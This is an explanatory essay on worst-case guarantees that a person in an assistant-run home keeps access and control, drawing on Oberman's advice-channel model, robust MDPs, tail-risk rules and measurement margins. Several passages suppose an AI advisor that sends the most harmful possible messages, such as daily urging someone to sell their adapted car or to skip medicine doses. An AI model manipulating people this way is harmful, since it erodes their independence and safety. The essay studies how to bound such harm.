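A threshold of 15 places is little help to someone who can't get out on the day they need to, because the lift has failed or because they followed bad advice from the assistant. A worst-case guarantee should hold on that day too. But no guarantee holds whatever happens, since a flood can defeat any of them, so the designer has to name what may vary and by how much. It could be:

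- the goal the person pursues
- the assistant's behaviour
- the model that predicts what the person's actions lead to
- chance, such as whether the lift answers a particular call
- the error in the measured level.

### The goal with the lowest level

Suppose the garden now has its own door, so closing the front door cuts off only the street. The person keeps 15 of their 16 places and 98% of their bits, which meets a 90% threshold on either measure, but they can no longer get to the street.

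The minimum over goals detects this loss:

level = min over goals g of C(g)

C(g) is the probability that the person achieves g if they try. Closing the front door lowers the level from 1 to 0, however well the person can do everything else.

The minimum depends on which goals the designer includes. If every conceivable goal counts, the minimum is always 0, because some goals, such as being in two rooms at once, are impossible. A threshold of 90% of that minimum is also 0, so the assistant could lock every door and still meet it.

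If the designer instead required every conceivable goal to stay at 90% of its own reference level, no assistant could comply, because some goals conflict. For example, an assistant can't both keep a letter in the house and post it so that it arrives tomorrow.

A useful guarantee needs a list of protected goals, such as the six essential places the person named when setting their own threshold. It might require that the person can reach each place within 15 minutes on 95% of attempts.

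Such a rule applies to each trip, not to the whole day. If a person makes all six trips in a day and each succeeds or fails independently, all six succeed on only 74% of days. Raising that to 95% would require each trip to succeed 99.1% of the time.

### Whatever the assistant does

The household figures so far hold only if the assistant opens every door it has not decided to lock. A worst-case guarantee must hold whatever the assistant does. If its motors can hold any door shut, the person is guaranteed access to only one place, the room they are in. If every door has a release that disconnects the motor, they are guaranteed 12, because the doors to the other four are too heavy for them to open. To guarantee 15, the designer would have to fit at least three of those four doors with a powered button that bypasses the assistant.

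An assistant that only gives advice seems less of a threat, since the person can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out how much control a person can lose to such an advisor. In his model, a share ε of the person's actions follows the advice and the rest follows the person's own plan. For a goal u, the guaranteed value is

W(u) = max over the person's policies of (min over the advisor's messages of V(u))

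where V(u) is the total discounted value that the person obtains for that goal. To find W(u), take one of the person's policies, work out which messages would do it the most damage, and note the value that remains. Then do the same for every other policy and keep the best result.

Oberman's smallest example has a single state. In each round, the person can do a hard task that they value at 1 or an easy one that they value at 0. Without an advisor, they always do the hard task. Suppose the advisor always recommends the easy task, and the person follows the advice 10% of the time. Their best policy is still to choose the hard task whenever they act on their own plan, so they do it in 90% of rounds. Their guaranteed value is 90% of the unassisted value, which just meets a 90% threshold. If they followed the advice 11% of the time, their guaranteed value would fall below the threshold.

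Oberman defines a person's power as the set of guaranteed values, one for every possible goal. One situation gives at least as much power as another only if its guaranteed value is at least as high for every goal. This is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked. In Oberman's example, neither a wealthy housebound person nor a poor person who can move freely ranks above the other, because each can do things the other can't. The order also can't rank the situations before and after the assistant closes the cellar and opens a courtyard.

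When the order does rank two situations, it agrees with every measure of power that never falls when guaranteed values rise. Oberman proves that a larger ε never raises the guaranteed value of any goal, as long as the advisor can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. A designer can therefore limit ε without first deciding which of those measures is right.

### Caps and one-off checks

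A small share of followed advice can cause a large loss when a single action has lasting effects. If each round is worth at most 1, the most anyone can obtain in total is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Oberman proves that the guaranteed value falls short of the unassisted value by at most

ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. If 5% of actions follow advice, the loss could be as much as 5, or half the total. To keep the loss within a tenth of the total, the designer would have to cap ε at 1%. Actual losses can be much smaller than the formula's ceiling. The single-state example loses only 10% when ε is 10%, because a bad action there affects only one round.

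The cap must be set outside the relationship, so that nothing in the conversation can change it. For example, a separate system could let the assistant's advice through on only a random 1% of decisions. The limit on the loss then holds at every moment, for every goal and any messages.

But the cap doesn't undo losses caused by earlier advice. Suppose the assistant recommends every day that the person sell their adapted car, which they could never afford to replace. If they have a 1% chance of following the advice each day, the chance that they still have the car is 37% after 100 days and less than 3% after a year. If the designer recalculates the guarantee each day from the person's new situation, the guarantee doesn't count the loss of the car. Oberman leaves open the problem of finding a constraint that limits this kind of loss.

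Discounting can also make the loss look small. Suppose each day with the car is worth 1 and each day without it is worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, the expected loss counted from the first day is only 8% of the total, because the days on which the person is likely to have no car come late and get little weight. A cap therefore works best alongside a fixed reference level, such as the level at installation.

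A one-time check at installation gives much less protection than a lasting cap, because it certifies the share of actions that follow advice on that day, and the share can change afterwards. Oberman proves that for any certified share below 100%, and any proposed limit on the loss short of total loss, there is a case that passes the check and later exceeds the limit. Checking each message separately doesn't help. No single message can shift behaviour by more than the current share, so every message passes. Oberman adds that his result concerns what such checks can certify and does not imply a large loss in every deployment.

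Oberman's model also leaves out a common response to advice. A driver who hears an unexpected recommendation may guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. Oberman shows that people able to use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as his formula gives them, so the formula may understate what they can guarantee.

### When the model may be wrong

Designers usually calculate attainable values from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state and the reward. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the standard version assumes that the probabilities are known precisely. A robust version replaces them with an uncertainty set, which contains all the plausible values. Grand-Clément (2026), in his own *Robust Markov Decision Processes*,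 describes the calculation as a game in which the person picks a policy and an opponent then picks the least favourable model from the set:

guaranteed value = max over policies of (min over plausible models of V)

Suppose a home lift answered 90 of 100 test calls, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 96% for its true rate. A ramp got the person to the street in time on 870 of 1,000 attempts, so its true rate is probably between 85% and 89%. Under the ordinary calculation, which uses the observed rates, the lift is the better option and the person's level is 90%. Under the robust calculation, which uses the lowest plausible rates, the ramp is better, and the person's level is 85%, compared with 84% for the lift. If the requirement is 88%, the person meets it under the ordinary calculation but not under the robust one.

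More testing can raise the guarantee without any change to the building. If the lift answered 360 of 400 calls, its interval would narrow to between 87% and 93%, and the person's guaranteed value would rise to 87%.

The size of the uncertainty set determines how far the designer can trust the result. Grand-Clément notes that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95%. But the set contains the true model only if it covers the true value of every probability. With 16 independent estimates, each with its own 95% interval, the chance that all the intervals contain the true values is only 44%. Using 99.7% intervals raises it to about 95%.

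#### Separate and linked faults

Suppose a person has to go through two doors to reach the street. One door has a faulty motor and opens only 80% of the time, but nobody knows which. Whichever it is, the person reaches the street on 80% of attempts. Assuming the worst case for each door separately treats both as faulty and gives a success rate of 64%.

*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) warns that taking the worst case separately in each state can lead to "highly conservative solutions". It proposes making the probabilities depend on shared factors. In a home, one such factor might be a weak power supply that affects both the lift and the doors.

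Separate worst cases remain common because they are much easier to calculate. An algorithm can find the worst next step from each state and repeat until the values settle. Grand-Clément explains that for uncertainty sets in general, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large problem. In a home with two suspect doors, the designer can avoid this difficulty by calculating both possibilities.

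#### People who learn

Another of Grand-Clément's examples resembles a panel with two unlabelled buttons, one that always works and one that never does. A person who follows a fixed rule and ignores experience can do no better than press at random, which succeeds half the time. A person who remembers the first result succeeds every time after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fixed rule guarantees 50% of the best possible total, and remembering guarantees about 90%.

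A guarantee based on fixed rules is too low for most people, but it may be about right for someone with severe memory problems. Before taking the maximum over policies, the designer has to decide which ones the person could carry out.

### Thresholds on bad days

Even when the model is correct, a lift with any chance of failing might fail on every call. A guarantee against every possible run of bad luck would rule out all lifts, so designers limit how often bad outcomes occur or how severe they are.

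Suppose the person can reach 16 places on 94% of days, 12 on 4% of days, and only their own room on the remaining 2%. The table compares this pattern with one in which they can reach 16 places on 94% of days and only their room on the other 6%.

| Rule | 12 places on 4% of days, one on 2% | One place on 6% of days |
|---|---|---|
| The mean must be at least 15 places | 15.54, passes | 15.10, passes |
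| At most 10% of days may be below 15 places | 6%, passes | 6%, passes |
| The worst 10% of days must average at least 10 places | 11.4, passes | 7.0, fails |

The mean doesn't show the bad days because the many good ones outweigh them. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same objection to the usual practice of limiting a robot's expected cost. The second rule limits the number of bad days but not how bad they are. In the second pattern, the person spends about 22 days a year in one room, and the rule treats those days the same as days with 14 places open.

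The third rule uses the average of the worst cases, which researchers call conditional value-at-risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that this measure is sensitive to extreme outcomes, and *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) adopts it because it can distinguish between events beyond the cut-off. In the first pattern, the worst 10% of days consist of 2% with one place, 4% with 12 and 4% with 16, so their average is 11.4.

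When both rules use the same minimum number of places and the same share of days, the tail-average rule is stricter. If more than 10% of days were below 15 places, the worst 10% would all be below 15, and so would their average. A tail average of at least 15 therefore ensures that no more than 10% of days are below 15. Keeping to that 10% limit doesn't ensure a tail average of at least 15, since the first pattern has only 6% of days below 15 but a tail average of 11.4.

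Rare events are also hard to estimate. A designer who allows bad days 1% of the time and has 100 days of records can expect to see one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that estimates based on counting breaches or averaging the tail become unstable when the permitted share is this small. Their method, Canary, needs only the mean and the standard deviation σ. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean on one side, whatever the shape of its distribution. For a minimum threshold with a permitted share ε of bad days, the condition is

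mean ≥ threshold + σ × √(1/ε − 1)

If ε is 10%, the mean has to be at least three standard deviations above the threshold. In the first pattern, σ is 2.22 places, so the mean would have to be at least 21.7, but the home has only 16 places. The pattern therefore fails the condition, even though it easily meets the 10% limit.

Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their method, Canary, leaves fewer acceptable policies to choose from, but it was the only method they tried that reliably kept breaches within the permitted share in all three of their simulated environments. Counting the bad days directly makes more sense for the household, where the number of places is capped and the designer can keep records for years.

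### A safety margin for measurement error

The designer sees only an estimate of the person's level. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of s. The estimate is then more than 1.645 × s too high only 5% of the time. Subtracting that amount gives a lower confidence limit, which is at or below the true level 95% of the time. If the designer requires this limit to reach the threshold, the rule becomes

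estimate ≥ threshold + 1.645 × s

and the safety margin is 1.645 × s.

Suppose the lift must answer 90% of calls, and the designer tests it with 100. Near the threshold, s is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the margin is 4.9 points and the lift has to answer at least 95 calls. A lift just below the threshold would still pass about 6% of the time. (The figure is not exactly 5%, partly because calls come in whole numbers.)

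Because of the margin, lifts that meet the threshold often fail the test. The table shows how often this happens. With 400 calls, the margin is half as wide, and the lift has to answer 370 of them to pass.

| True share of calls answered | Fails with 100 test calls | Fails with 400 test calls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 92% | 82% | 60% |
| 95% | 38% | about 1% |
| 97% | 8% | almost never |

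If the designer repeats the 100-call test every week, even a lift that answers 97% of calls will set off about four false alarms a year. Each one might lead to an unnecessary repair visit or stop the assistant from making a harmless change, and people may start to ignore the alarm. The designer can reduce false alarms by including more calls in each test, fitting a better lift or accepting a higher risk of missing a real breach.

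A relative threshold needs a wider margin because the reference level is also an estimate. If both estimates have independent errors of size s, the difference between the current level and 90% of the reference level has an error of s × √(1 + 0.9²), or 1.35 × s. The margin therefore grows from 1.645 × s to 2.21 × s. Song and colleagues' estimates for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle would need a margin of 0.35 bits, which is more than the average level of the agents that reasoned step by step.

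A margin can also serve as an early warning. The robot in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* starts to incur a cost when it gets near an obstacle, before it is close enough to count as a collision. Similarly, the household could call an engineer when the lift's measured rate drops below 95%, but wait for good evidence that the rate is below 90% before forbidding further changes that depend on the lift.

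A margin of this kind does not protect against systematic error. If the designer tests the lift only in dry weather and it fails in the rain, an estimate from 400 calls will be as biased as one from 100. To account for that risk, the uncertainty set should include a plausible model in which the lift is less reliable than the tests suggest.

### Is this too cautious?

Combining several cautious assumptions can produce a guaranteed rate far below what the person experiences. Suppose they get to the street on 95% of attempts, but the rate is 90% under the worst plausible model. If 10% of their actions follow advice and the calculation assumes that this advice always keeps them at home, the guaranteed rate is 0.9 × 90%, or 81%. This falls short of a 90% requirement, even though the person's actual rate meets it.

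Part of this pessimism comes from poor comparisons, which a designer can correct. Suppose the assistant plans to lock the cellar, and the lift's true rate is between 84% and 96%. If the designer compares the worst case after the change with the best case before it, access to the street appears to fall to 84/96, or 87.5%, of its former level. That is below a 90% threshold, even though locking the cellar doesn't affect the lift. If the designer instead compares before and after under the same model, access to the street is unchanged in every model. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists a related approach called robust baseline regret, which judges a policy by how far it could fall short of a baseline policy. The uncertainty that both policies share then largely cancels out.

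Deciding how much to distrust the assistant is harder. Oberman defends assuming the most harmful possible message, though this may seem perverse because developers build assistants to help. He draws on republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. In his example, an advisor always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person does the hard task in every round, but if 10% of their actions follow advice, their guaranteed value is still only 90%. Oberman argues that the advisor's kindness does not restore the guarantee, because the person could not resist if the kindness stopped.

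This reply is convincing for door locks, because an update or an intruder could change how the software behaves overnight and a manual release costs little. It is less convincing where following advice greatly benefits the person, and Oberman himself notes that a cap limits helpful influence as well as harmful influence.

Suppose someone remembers their medicine 60% of the time on their own and takes it 95% of the time when they follow the assistant's reminders. If a cap lets them follow only 10% of the reminders, they take it 63.5% of the time. Without a cap, they could follow every reminder and reach 95%, but their guaranteed value would be zero, because the assistant could tell them to skip every dose. Many people would reasonably prefer to have no cap.

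The designer can avoid much of this conflict by limiting what the assistant may say instead of how often the person may follow it. If the assistant can only send reminders a pharmacist has scheduled, the worst it can do is stay silent. The guaranteed value is then 60%, the same as without the assistant, and the person still takes their medicine 95% of the time when the reminders arrive. This works because a medicine schedule has few correct messages, but nobody could list all the safe messages for an assistant that advises people about money or relationships.
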